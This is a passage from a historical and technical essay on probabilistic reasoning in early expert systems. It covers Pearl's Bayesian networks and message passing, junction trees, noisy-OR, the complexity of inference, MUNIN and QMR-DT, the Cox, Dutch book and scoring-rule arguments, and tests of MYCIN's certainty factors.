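If the evidence blocks every path between two variables in one of these ways, they are conditionally independent. An expert can check this by looking at the graph, before anyone has supplied a number. Pearl considered this important because people who hesitate to state a probability can usually say easily whether one thing affects another. These independence relationships also hold when the probability estimates are careless. Even if Holmes badly misjudges John's reliability, John's call never counts as evidence about Mary in the network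 once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang.

An expert may add the variables in any order, but a poor order produces a more complicated graph. If Holmes started with the phone calls and worked back to their causes, he would need an arrow from Mary's call to John's, arrows from both calls to the alarm, and an arrow from burglary to earthquake. The network would then need 13 numbers instead of 10 to describe the same distribution.

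Pearl gave a more extreme case, a detector that goes off if any of several tossed coins lands heads. If the coins are added to the graph first, each needs only one arrow, to the detector, but if the detector is added first, every variable needs an arrow to every later one. Pearl thought people tend to draw the same graphs because they share an understanding of what causes what.

### Solving the alarm puzzle

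Suppose first that Holmes knows that the alarm is ringing. The standard numbers imply the following for a million nights:

| What happened | Nights | Nights when the alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 1.9 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 997 |

The alarm rings on about 2,516 nights, and there is a burglary on 940 of them, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is about 0.37. If Holmes then learns of an earthquake, only the nights with earthquakes count. The alarm rings on about 581 of these, and 1.9 of those also have a burglary, so the probability falls to about 0.003. This effect, called explaining away, follows from the ten numbers without a special rule. If the alarm's state is unknown and nobody has phoned, learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary, which stays at 0.001.

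In the original puzzle Holmes knows only about the calls. John's call raises the probability of a burglary from 0.001 to only 0.016, because John often phones when there is no alarm. Mary's call then raises it to 0.28. Simple Bayes applied directly to the burglary would give 0.50, because it ignores the connection between the calls. When Holmes hears and believes the radio report of the earthquake, the probability drops from 0.28 to 0.003.

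No set of modular rules could reproduce these answers. News of an earthquake raises the probability of an alarm from 0.003 to 0.29 but should not affect belief in a burglary. John's call raises the probability of an alarm only to 0.04, but it makes a burglary sixteen times as likely. A formula that takes only the alarm's probability as input cannot give both results.

The rule cannot have one fixed strength either. The alarm's likelihood ratio in favour of a burglary is 940 if Holmes knows there was no earthquake, but 3.3 if he knows there was one.

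Two causes of a common effect do not always explain each other away. If a machine rarely fails unless two faults occur together, finding one fault in a broken machine makes the other more likely. The graph shows only that the two causes become dependent once we see their effect. Whether finding one makes the other more or less likely depends on the numbers in the table.

### Pearl's message passing

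Adding up entries of the joint table is practical for five variables but not for fifty. Pearl wanted a method in which each step involved only a variable and its neighbours in the graph. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, traces the idea to a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, who argued that readers combine what they expect with what they see on the page. Pearl noticed that neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR could reason in both directions like this, and began to treat the links of a graph as channels for messages.

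The danger was circular reasoning. A suspected burglary makes an alarm more probable, which could strengthen the suspicion, which could make the alarm more probable still. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl solved this problem for trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. The program stores the support a variable receives from its causes separately from the support it receives from its effects. When it sends a message across a link, it leaves out whatever arrived across that link.

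The 1986 paper illustrates this with a murder trial. One of three suspects is the killer, and the testimony so far gives suspects 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of guilt of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability that the killer was the last person to hold the weapon is 0.8, and for each of the other two suspects it is 0.1. The probability that suspect 1 held it last is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66.

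A laboratory then compares the fingerprints on the weapon with those of the suspects and reports likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The program multiplies these by the probabilities for the last holder and rescales the results to sum to 1. It also sends the killer variable a message with the likelihood of the report for each possible killer. For suspect 1 this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and for the others it is 0.61 and 0.54. Multiplying these by the probabilities from the testimony and rescaling raises the probability that suspect 1 is the killer to 0.84.

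Finally, suspect 1 produces an alibi that would be ten times as likely if he were innocent as if he were guilty. The program combines the alibi with the testimony and the laboratory's message to update the killer variable. It then sends a message back down to the variable for the last holder. This message includes the testimony and the alibi but not the fingerprints, because that variable already includes them.

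| | Killer: suspects 1, 2 and 3 | Last to hold the weapon: suspects 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony only | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 |
| With the fingerprint report | 0.84, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.74, 0.14, 0.12 |
| With the alibi | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 |

The paper gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26 for the killer's identity after the alibi. These figures count the fingerprint report twice, because they come from multiplying by probabilities that already include it. The paper warns against this kind of mistake on the same page.

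In a tree-shaped network, the effects of new evidence spread in a single pass. If every variable had its own processor, the time required would be proportional to the length of the longest path.

Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended the method in 1983 to variables with several parents, as long as no two variables are connected by more than one path. The alarm network meets this condition. After both neighbours have called, the message from alarm to burglary carries a likelihood ratio of about 397. If Holmes also knows there has been an earthquake, the ratio falls to 3.3. If nobody has called, the ratio is 1 whether or not there has been an earthquake.

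### Networks with loops

Many real problems have more than one path between two variables. For example, a storm can set off an alarm and make a dog bark, and a neighbour may phone about either. The two paths from the storm to the call form a loop. Pearl warned that if a program ignored such loops, messages could circulate indefinitely without settling on the right answer.

One of Pearl's remedies was to calculate the result assuming a storm, repeat the calculation assuming no storm, and average the two with appropriate weights. This breaks the loop, but the work doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable that the program has to fix this way. Ten such variables would require 1,024 calculations.

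In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method that turns any network into a tree of clusters. Suppose, for example, that the probability of a storm is 0.2. The alarm rings with probability 0.5 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise. The dog barks with the same probabilities, and once we know whether there is a storm, its barking is independent of the alarm. The neighbour phones with probability 0.9 if the alarm rings and the dog barks, 0.5 if only one of these happens, and 0 if neither does.

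1. The program links any two parents of the same variable and removes the arrowheads. Here it links the alarm and the barking, because both affect the call.
2. If any loop of four or more variables has no link across it, the program adds one. The link between the alarm and the barking already crosses the only such loop.
3. It finds the largest groups in which every variable has a link to every other, and arranges them in a tree. One cluster contains the storm, the alarm and the barking. The other contains the alarm, the barking and the call.
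4. It places each probability table in a cluster that contains all its variables, and multiplies the tables within each cluster.
5. It enters the evidence and passes messages between clusters about the variables they share.

When the neighbour phones, the cluster containing the call sends a likelihood for each combination of alarm and barking. The program multiplies these by the probabilities in the other cluster:

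| Alarm and barking | With a storm | Without a storm | Likelihood of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.9 |
| Alarm only | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| Barking only | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.648 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.095 with a storm and 0.079 without one, so the probability of a storm rises from 0.2 to 0.55. The probability of an alarm, calculated from the same products, rises from 0.18 to 0.65.

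In a larger tree, the program passes messages inwards to one cluster and then back out, after which every cluster contains the correct probabilities. Loops no longer matter because the clusters and the links between them already account for them. The drawback is that clusters can be large, since each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of entries in its cluster.

### Getting the numbers from experts

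A table also becomes too large if a variable has many parents. If ten diseases can cause a fever, the table for fever needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of diseases, and no doctor could estimate them all. Kim and Pearl had already noted that such tables were hard to obtain, and proposed building them from the link between each cause and the effect.

The most common shortcut of this kind is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own probability of producing the effect, and that whatever stops one cause from working is independent of whatever stops the others. The effect is then absent only if all the causes that are present fail to produce it:

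P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

Suppose a cold alone makes someone sneeze with probability 0.6, and an allergy alone with probability 0.8. If the person has both, the probability of sneezing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. For ten diseases, the expert supplies ten numbers instead of 1,024. Henrion and colleagues suggest adding one more, a "leak" probability that the effect occurs without any of the listed causes.

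The assumption is often reasonable. In the standard alarm table, a burglary alone sets off the alarm with probability 0.94 and an earthquake alone with probability 0.29. For both together, the noisy-OR gives 0.96, close to the table's 0.95. The noisy-OR would be a poor choice if one disease suppressed another's symptoms, or if two causes had to act together to produce an effect.

Supporters of networks also argued that experts find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how often the symptom indicates the disease. Heckerman cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are usually most comfortable reasoning from cause to effect. Kim and Pearl claimed that such judgments were also more valid.

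An earlier experiment, reported in Burns and Pearl's *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (1980), gives little support to this stronger claim. In it, 107 engineering undergraduates answered 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students, who were paid according to their accuracy, estimated the proportions. For some pairs of questions they judged how common the effect was given the cause, and for others how common the cause was given the effect.

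Burns and Pearl compared the students' direct estimates with values calculated by Bayes' theorem from their estimates in the opposite direction. Only nine of the differences were statistically significant, of which six favoured judgments from cause to effect and three favoured judgments from effect to cause. The students were estimating everyday facts outside their professional expertise, so doctors might do better in one direction. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that causal estimates are always more accurate.

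The better argument is that causal estimates stay useful in more places, as in the earlier example of burns in two hospitals. Heckerman points out that an expert who prefers to estimate from effect to cause can reverse the arrow, provided the rest of the network still expresses the right dependencies.

The developers of GEMS, a program for diagnosing faults in electric power generators, began with rules and certainty factors. Henrion and colleagues report that they ran into difficulties and converted the program to a network, although they had no experience with probabilistic methods. The network had about 1,000 nodes and 1,300 links, most of them noisy-ORs. The developers found it easier to use and a much more natural way to represent what the experts knew about causes.

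### Why inference can still be hard

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method works for any network in principle, but some networks produce very large clusters. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network could also be used to solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems quickly.

One of these problems is to decide whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of logical conditions. We can turn it into a network by giving each answer a probability of 0.5 and adding variables that check the conditions. The last variable is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that it is true is above zero exactly when a solution exists, so a program that could always calculate this probability quickly would also solve every such problem quickly.

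Some researchers hoped to avoid the difficulty by settling for approximate answers. The simplest approach, which Henrion called logic sampling, uses random numbers to simulate the network from causes to effects and counts the results. This works well for prediction, but for diagnosis the program has to discard every simulation that doesn't match the evidence. In the alarm puzzle, both neighbours call in only about 2 of every 1,000 simulations, so the program would discard the rest. A later version, likelihood weighting, fixes the calls as observed and weights each simulation by how probable the simulated causes make those calls.

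In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is also NP-hard in general, even if the allowed error is any fixed amount below 0.5. A fast method with that accuracy would let us solve the logical problem above. We would assume that all the conditions hold and estimate the probability that the first answer is "yes". If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability cannot be zero, so "yes" must be part of some solution. If the estimate is lower, "no" must be part of one. We could fix that answer and repeat the process for the next, eventually finding a complete solution if one exists.

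These results describe the worst cases, so a typical diagnostic network is not necessarily hard to use. Experts usually name only a few direct causes for each variable, and if the loops are small, the clusters are small too. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, performed exact inference in under a second. In a simple Bayes model or a tree, inference takes time proportional to the number of variables. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty, as two large medical networks showed.

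### MUNIN and QMR-DT

A team at the University of Aalborg in Denmark built MUNIN to diagnose disorders of the nerves and muscles. It had about 1,000 variables with up to seven values each, and many variables were connected by more than one path. Even if each variable had only two values, a full joint table would have had more than 10^300 entries. HUGIN, a general program for building and running Bayesian networks, calculated exact diagnostic probabilities for MUNIN in under five seconds. This is strong evidence that exact inference was practical for a large network with loops, though speed does not measure how often the diagnoses were right.

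QMR-DT, a harder case, began as a reformulation of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), an internal medicine program that used its own numerical scores for the links between diseases and findings. QMR covered almost 600 diseases, about 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh converted its scores into probabilities and added prior probabilities from data on how common the diseases were.

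Their first version put diseases in one layer and findings in another. It assumed that diseases were independent given the patient's age and sex, and that findings were independent given the diseases. Unlike simple Bayes, it allowed a patient to have several diseases at once. Each finding had a noisy-OR table, so the links needed about 40,000 numbers, plus 4,000 leak probabilities. Findings were linked to ten diseases on average, and a full table for just one finding with ten possible causes would have needed 1,024 numbers.

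The noisy-OR made it possible to build the network, but it did not make exact inference practical. Because so many diseases shared findings, the network contained too many intersecting loops for the standard exact methods. The researchers instead used likelihood weighting and a search program called TOP N, which could find the most probable combinations of diseases within seconds.

QMR-DT performed about as well as QMR on a number of test cases. This was a modest result for a method whose supporters considered it more rational than the alternatives, but medical experts had spent years carefully working out QMR's scores, and the network took over most of that knowledge, including any mistakes in it. The comparison shows that a program could use probability on a problem of this size without losing accuracy, which many AI researchers in the 1970s had thought impossible.

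## Arguments that rational belief must follow probability

Besides claiming that probability worked in large programs such as QMR-DT, some researchers argued that anyone who expresses beliefs as numbers must either follow the rules of probability or reason badly. They gave three arguments, based on a theorem about degrees of belief, a losing set of bets, and a way of scoring forecasts.

### Cox's theorem

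In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published a proof that a few modest assumptions about degrees of belief lead to the rules of probability. The proof was little known in AI until the mid-1980s. Cheeseman cited Cox in 1985, and a year later Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, restated the assumptions as seven properties:

1. Clarity: every proposition is precise enough that someone who knew all the facts could say whether it is true.
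2. Scalar continuity: a single number expresses a degree of belief, and it can vary continuously between certain falsehood and certain truth.
3. Completeness: every well-defined proposition can have a degree of belief.
4. Context dependency: belief in one proposition can depend on belief in others.
5. Hypothetical conditioning: belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B supposing that A is true, and it rises with either.
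6. Complementarity: belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and falls as that belief rises.
7. Consistency: logically equivalent propositions have the same degree of belief.

The fifth property does not say how to combine the two beliefs, so let F be the unknown formula. Let x be the belief in A, y the belief in B supposing A, and z the belief in C supposing both. We can reach "A and B and C" by combining A with B and then adding C, or by combining B with C and then adding A. Consistency requires the same answer:

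F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

This excludes many formulas. Averaging 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the first order gives 0.55, and in the second order it gives 0.4. Taking the smallest number passes the test, but it breaks the fifth property, because raising the larger of two numbers leaves the result unchanged. Every formula that survives is multiplication on some scale. A similar argument about negation shows that we can choose the scale so that the beliefs in A and "not A" add up to 1. On that scale,

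p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B | A)

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

and Bayes' theorem follows from the first line. Nobody has to use this scale. Someone who prefers odds satisfies the theorem too, because odds convert to probabilities.

In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern exposed a gap in the proof. He constructed a world with only twelve possibilities and assigned degrees of belief to propositions about it. The beliefs met conditions like Cox's, but no change of scale could turn them into probabilities. The equation for F has to hold only for numbers that occur together as beliefs in a chain such as A, B and C. A finite world has finitely many such chains, so the equation can fail for other numbers without producing two answers to the same question. The gap matters for AI because most expert systems deal with a finite list of propositions.

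Mathematicians can close the gap with another assumption. The logician Jeff Paris had already stated one in 1994, that the degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which requires infinitely many propositions. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin later proposed that it must always be possible to refine the problem by adding new propositions. For example, a user could add the result of an unrelated wheel spin to a medical problem. This is a fair requirement for a general method, since nobody knows in advance what questions it will be used to answer. But someone building a system for one fixed set of diseases could reject it, because it concerns propositions that the system doesn't need to include.

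### Dutch books

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti had separately developed an argument from betting by the early 1930s. It assumes that a person's degree of belief in a proposition is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and that they will buy or sell at this price and accept several such bets together. It also assumes that no rational person accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose, known as a Dutch book.

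Suppose a specialist sees strong evidence for Pseudomonas and little for anything else, and gives "Pseudomonas" 0.7 and "some other organism" 0.1. A bookmaker buys a ticket on each from the specialist:

| Ticket | Specialist receives | Specialist pays if it is Pseudomonas | Specialist pays if it is another organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pseudomonas" | $0.70 | $1 | $0 |
| "Another organism" | $0.10 | $0 | $1 |
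| Both | $0.80 | $1 | $1 |

The specialist loses 20 cents whatever the organism is. If the two numbers added up to more than 1, the bookmaker would sell the tickets instead, and the specialist would still lose. The specialist can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the numbers add up to exactly 1.

A similar argument supports the multiplication rule. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to a burn, 0.8 to a lesion if there is a burn, and 0.3 instead of 0.4 to the two together. The bookmaker buys a ticket on "burn and lesion" from this person for $0.30. The bookmaker also sells them a ticket on the lesion for $0.80, refundable if there is no burn, and eight-tenths of a ticket on the burn for $0.40. The person loses 10 cents whether there is a burn with a lesion, a burn alone, or no burn.

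The weakest premise is that people must buy and sell at the same price. The specialist could pay up to $0.70 for a ticket on Pseudomonas but refuse to sell one for less than $0.90, because the evidence for another organism amounts to only 0.1. No bookmaker could then guarantee a profit. These prices match the belief and plausibility that Dempster-Shafer theory would assign. Shafer did not want to defend belief functions by betting, since he thought evidence could justify a judgment without saying how anyone would gamble on it.

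Patrick Suppes, who later sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had also questioned the demand for exact numbers. *The measurement of belief* (1974) examines the claim that axioms which always produce a single probability distribution describe pure rationality, and considers inexact measurements as an alternative. Even exact probabilities for some statements may determine only a range for another. In an example by Jim Baldwin of the University of Bristol, P has a probability of 4/5 and "not P, or Q" has a probability of 2/3. The probability of Q can then be anything from 7/15 to 2/3, and choosing one value would require more information.

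### Scoring rules

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley replaced the bookmaker with a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. The best-known such penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, under which a person expects the best score by reporting their true belief. If your true belief is p and you report r, your expected penalty is

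p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

You can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p. If your actual belief is 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1. Some other plausible penalties favor a dishonest report. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, you would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

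Lindley assumed that a person gives a number to each of several propositions, that the penalties add up, and that nobody should choose numbers if others would do better in every possible case. The specialist's 0.7 and 0.1 fail this test under the Brier score:

| Numbers for "Pseudomonas" and "another organism" | Penalty if it is Pseudomonas | Penalty if it is another organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
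| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Lindley proved that the same result holds under a wide range of smooth scoring rules, including some that are not proper. Anyone who wants to avoid stating numbers that score worse than some alternative in every case must state probabilities, or numbers that a fixed formula converts into probabilities.

This removes the worry that the result depends on a cunning opponent, but it still requires one number for each proposition. A supporter of belief functions can reply that 0.7 and 0.1 described the strength of the evidence and should not be scored as forecasts. That reply is consistent, but a doctor choosing a drug also needs a forecast.

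In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) issued a challenge, claiming that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better. He supported this with examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions.

### What each rival rejects

All three arguments depend on premises, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can look for a premise to reject. Horvitz and colleagues checked each rival method against Cox's properties to find which one it did not satisfy.

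Dempster-Shafer theory does not represent belief in a proposition with a single number. Horvitz and colleagues attribute this to its lack of completeness, since it allows some well-defined propositions to have no degree of belief. They take an example from Shafer that resembles Betty's report of the fallen tree. Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly otherwise, says that the streets are slippery, which in Shafer's method gives a belief of 0.8 that they are. A Bayesian also needs a prior, which Shafer's method leaves out, and the chance that a careless remark is right. If that chance is 0.5, Fred's report raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.9, but a prior of 0.1 only to 0.5.

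Fuzzy logic, when applied to vague words, rejects the premise that every proposition is definitely true or false. In a later email, Lotfi Zadeh attributed the fundamental limits of probability theory to its basis in two-valued logic. Horvitz and colleagues replied that a vague statement can always be replaced with uncertainty about a precise one, and that vagueness is harmful when the stakes are high. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that cancer is "somewhat likely", that the tumour is "quite large" and that patients "usually" survive the operation. The patient would want to know more before agreeing to surgery. The example gives a good reason to be precise when possible, but it does not show that "large" has a sharp boundary.

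Some programs treated fuzzy degrees as degrees of belief and gave "A and B" the smaller of the degrees for A and B. This rule violates a different premise, that belief in "A and B" must take account of how one proposition depends on the other. Someone who gives 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and 0.5 to "John Doe is alive" must then give 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive", and would pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket that can never win.

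Certainty factors also ignore dependence. Horvitz and colleagues call the original model inconsistent. Heckerman's version is consistent and keeps to probability theory, but it treats all evidence as conditionally independent. It is an approximation that is hard to see as a rival account of rational belief, and the best argument for it was convenience. The theorems therefore weakened the case for certainty factors more than the case for fuzzy logic or Dempster-Shafer theory, whose supporters had principled reasons for rejecting a premise of the theorems.

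### Cheeseman and his critics

Cheeseman went furthest, writing in 1985 that "probability is all that is needed" and that the difficulties that had led others to invent new methods existed only in the inventors' minds. He treated fuzzy sets as probabilities under another name and answered two objections that supporters of belief functions often raised.

One objection was that a single number cannot show how well someone knows a probability. Saffiotti points out that a program might store "about 60%", "between 40% and 80%" and "exactly 60%" all as 0.6. Cheeseman answered the objection by imagining a black box that produces a string of digits. Before seeing any, you would give the next digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7. After seeing 10,000 digits, with each digit appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, you would still say 0.1. But you would expect further digits to alter your estimate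 less, and a probability distribution over the probability itself can record this. Its standard deviation would fall to about 0.003.

Cheeseman argued that the extra information matters only if you could gather more evidence before deciding. This answers the objection well, although you also need a way to obtain the distribution over probabilities.

The other objection was that anyone who assigns equal priors is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Cheeseman defended a principle called maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which way, should give a six a probability of 1/6, as for a fair die. That probability will change after some throws, but 1/6 was a correct summary of what the person knew before them.

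His example of a ship in the Atlantic shows why the principle needs care. If you know nothing else about its position, equal areas of sea should have equal probabilities. Because the ocean is wider near the equator, the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than a polar one. But if the ship has since obeyed an order to sail to a particular latitude, and interference garbled the order, each latitude should have the same probability. Probability theory alone doesn't determine which quantity to treat evenly, so someone has to decide, and Cheeseman admitted that complex problems offer no substitute for careful analysis.

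In 1988 Cheeseman extended the argument in *An Inquiry into Computer Understanding*. dblp's index of *Computational Intelligence*, Volume 4, lists more than twenty commentaries, followed by a fourteen-page reply from Cheeseman. The commentaries' titles range from "In praise of Bayes" to "Cheeseman: a travesty of truth". Several concern the relationship between probability and logic. Cheeseman regarded logic as an approximation to probability for propositions that are nearly certain. Russell Greiner titled his commentary "Against the unjustified use of probabilities", and Zadeh called his a partial dissent. Dempster, Shafer, Pearl and Spiegelhalter also contributed.

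Halpern wrote a separate response, *Let Many Flowers Bloom*, whose opening the blogger gusl reposted. Halpern considered probability the best available method and thought it helped to explain many of the others, including certainty factors and belief functions. But he argued that this did not mean every application, or every part of one, should use it. He also argued that people could use probability without accepting Cheeseman's Bayesian views, which left open how to assign the probabilities and how to compute with them. Halpern shared much of Cheeseman's enthusiasm, and his verdict on Cheeseman's claim seems the fairest.

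### Judgments and reasons

Other critics objected to the starting point of the Dutch book and scoring rule arguments, which assume that people already have degrees of belief and concern whether these are consistent with one another. Shafer had found such arguments unpersuasive since his student days. He preferred the nineteenth-century writer Augustin Cournot, who thought it evident that some propositions might have no numerical probability.

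In a 1985 paper, *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, Shafer and Amos Tversky compared probability and belief functions to languages, each with its own standard examples and rules for calculating. A person also needs a design, a plan for dividing a question into smaller judgments. One design might ask for the probability of each disease and then of each symptom given the disease, while another might assess the reliability of each witness separately. The best design depends on the evidence available.

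This explains why two careful people might analyse the same evidence differently, and it fits the experience of experts who had no number in mind until a programmer asked for one. But a method is still open to criticism, because someone who has constructed two judgments that would guarantee a loss if acted on together still has a reason to revise one of them.

Cohen and Grinberg, in *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* (1983), objected to representing uncertainty as numbers. An expert who gives a rule a strength of 0.6 has weighed reasons for and against its conclusion, but the program can't recover those reasons from the number. They proposed storing endorsements instead, which are records of the kind of evidence behind each conclusion, such as an eyewitness report, an assumption or a corroborating source. The program could then use the endorsements to rank conclusions and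 decide how to deal with conflicts.

Their example comes from FOLIO, a program that gave investment advice. It estimates a client's interest income at $35,000, but the client says $40,000. Since the estimate relied on an assumed interest rate, and rates fluctuate, the program could use the client's figure instead. The difference matters less when the program calculates total income of about $95,000, so it can use an average. The client's tax rate might then be 45% or 50%, but the program only needs to establish that the rate is "high", and both figures qualify.

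Cheeseman agreed that programs should keep track of their evidence but saw no reason to give up numbers. He rightly argued that endorsements can show which conclusion has the best support, but not whether even that conclusion is too unlikely to act on. Cohen and Grinberg were also right that a bare number leaves out too much. They mention a man convicted on an eyewitness's word before police found another man who looked very like him. A program that gave "eyewitness evidence" a single strength could not take that discovery into account, but a Bayesian network could if its builder had included a lookalike as another possible cause of the identification.

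### Choosing a method for each application

In a 1988 survey, Saffiotti argued that uncertainty takes many forms, so builders should treat the methods as alternatives and choose one for each application. In Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, many of the commentators supported this position or accepted that their own method had limits. One of them, Spiegelhalter, had just helped to make Bayesian networks practical, but he did not think probability could represent everything that people mean by "uncertainty".

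Zadeh suggested that Bayesian methods suit problems with stated probabilities and precise facts, that Dempster-Shafer theory can also handle some coarse facts, such as "Mary was born in March", and that fuzzy logic is for vague words. John Lemmer argued that experts find it hard to supply probabilities and should find belief functions much harder, because belief functions need more numbers with less intuitive meanings.

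Paul Cohen went further and called most of the published research on uncertainty irrelevant to the problems AI faced at the time. He argued that it concentrated on updating degrees of belief, when the important question was what a program should do in an uncertain situation.

The eclectic position avoids Cheeseman's overstatement, but it requires a reliable way to match methods to problems, which Clark and colleagues acknowledged nobody had. Many problems also involve more than one type of uncertainty. For example, a rule may infer an uncertain diagnosis from a "high" temperature. A program that uses one method for the vague word "high" and another for the uncertain diagnosis has to combine their results, and the eclectic position provided no rule for doing so.

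### Coherence and accuracy

Accepting every premise commits a person only to coherent numbers, meaning numbers that fit together as probabilities. Suppose a second specialist gives Pseudomonas 0.2 and another organism 0.8. These numbers are coherent, but if the organism is Pseudomonas, their Brier penalty is 1.28, compared with 0.10 for the first specialist's incoherent 0.7 and 0.1. Lindley's argument shows that some coherent pair, such as 0.8 and 0.2, has a lower penalty than the incoherent pair whichever organism is present, but not that the coherent pair an expert actually states will be accurate.

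Laskey wrote in a 1998 message to a mailing list that there was no proof that Bayesian methods perform better in the real world, since no theorem can show that any way of learning from experience will work there. The Leeds program for abdominal pain used Bayes' theorem throughout, but it lost accuracy when it had to rely on clinicians' estimates.

Cheeseman knew that people estimate probabilities poorly, and had seen experts give one estimate and later a completely different one. He thought interviewing experts better would not solve the problem, and recommended building expert systems directly from data.

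## Experiments that compared the methods

Many builders of expert systems thought the choice of method hardly mattered, because a program's advice depended on its medical or geological knowledge and any reasonable way of combining the numbers would lead to much the same conclusions. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), Heckerman recalls that someone defended this view at each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in AI. In *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (1986), Henrion complained that the view rested mainly on ideology, because hardly anyone had published a test.

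### Rounding MYCIN's numbers

The best evidence for the claim came from MYCIN. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation after rounding the certainty factors in the rules. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and moved each factor to the nearest dividing point. With two intervals, for example, only 0, 0.5 and 1 were left. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results, which compare MYCIN's advice before and after the rounding:

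| Intervals | Same organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The milder versions of the test were easier than they look, because the strengths the specialists used most often, 0.8 and 0.2, don't change on a scale with ten or five intervals. With two intervals, however, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, so strong evidence was treated as conclusive and weak evidence was ignored. Even then, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs.

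The experiment shows that MYCIN's specialists had little reason to argue over whether a rule's certainty factor should be 0.7 or 0.8. Because MYCIN still combined the rounded numbers in its usual way, the experiment did not test whether a different formula would have given the same advice.

Shortliffe and Buchanan had checked the certainty factor formula itself in 1975 by comparing it with a probabilistic model. Henrion reports that the formula rated strong combined evidence only about half as strong as it should have. This may not have mattered much, since MYCIN compared organisms with one another. But in a quarter of the cases, favourable evidence lowered the certainty factor or unfavourable evidence raised it.

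### Measuring the rivals against probability

To measure such errors, a researcher needs a correct answer for comparison. Ben Wise and Henrion proposed a way to get one in a 1986 paper, *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*. The difficulty is that a set of rules leaves most of the joint distribution open. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Treat the rule strengths as conditional probabilities, and find the joint distribution that agrees with them and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. This is the maximum entropy principle that Cheeseman had defended.
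2. Enter the facts of a case, changing the distribution as little as possible, and read off the probability of each conclusion.
3. Translate the same rules and facts into the rival method's numbers, and apply its formulas.
4. Translate the rival's conclusions back into probabilities, and compare them with those from step 2.

The first two steps have to stay separate. Suppose one rule gives a patient with a swollen belly and morning sickness a 40% chance of pregnancy, and another gives men no chance. The 40% figure depends on the possibility that the patient is a woman. If the patient turns out to be a man, the program must be able to discard that figure, which it could not do if it had to satisfy the rules and the facts at the same time.

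For the translation, Wise and Henrion treated a fuzzy degree as a probability. They mapped a certainty factor of 1 to a probability of 1, a factor of 0 to the prior probability, and a factor of −1 to a probability of 0, and interpolated linearly between these points. They treated belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability.

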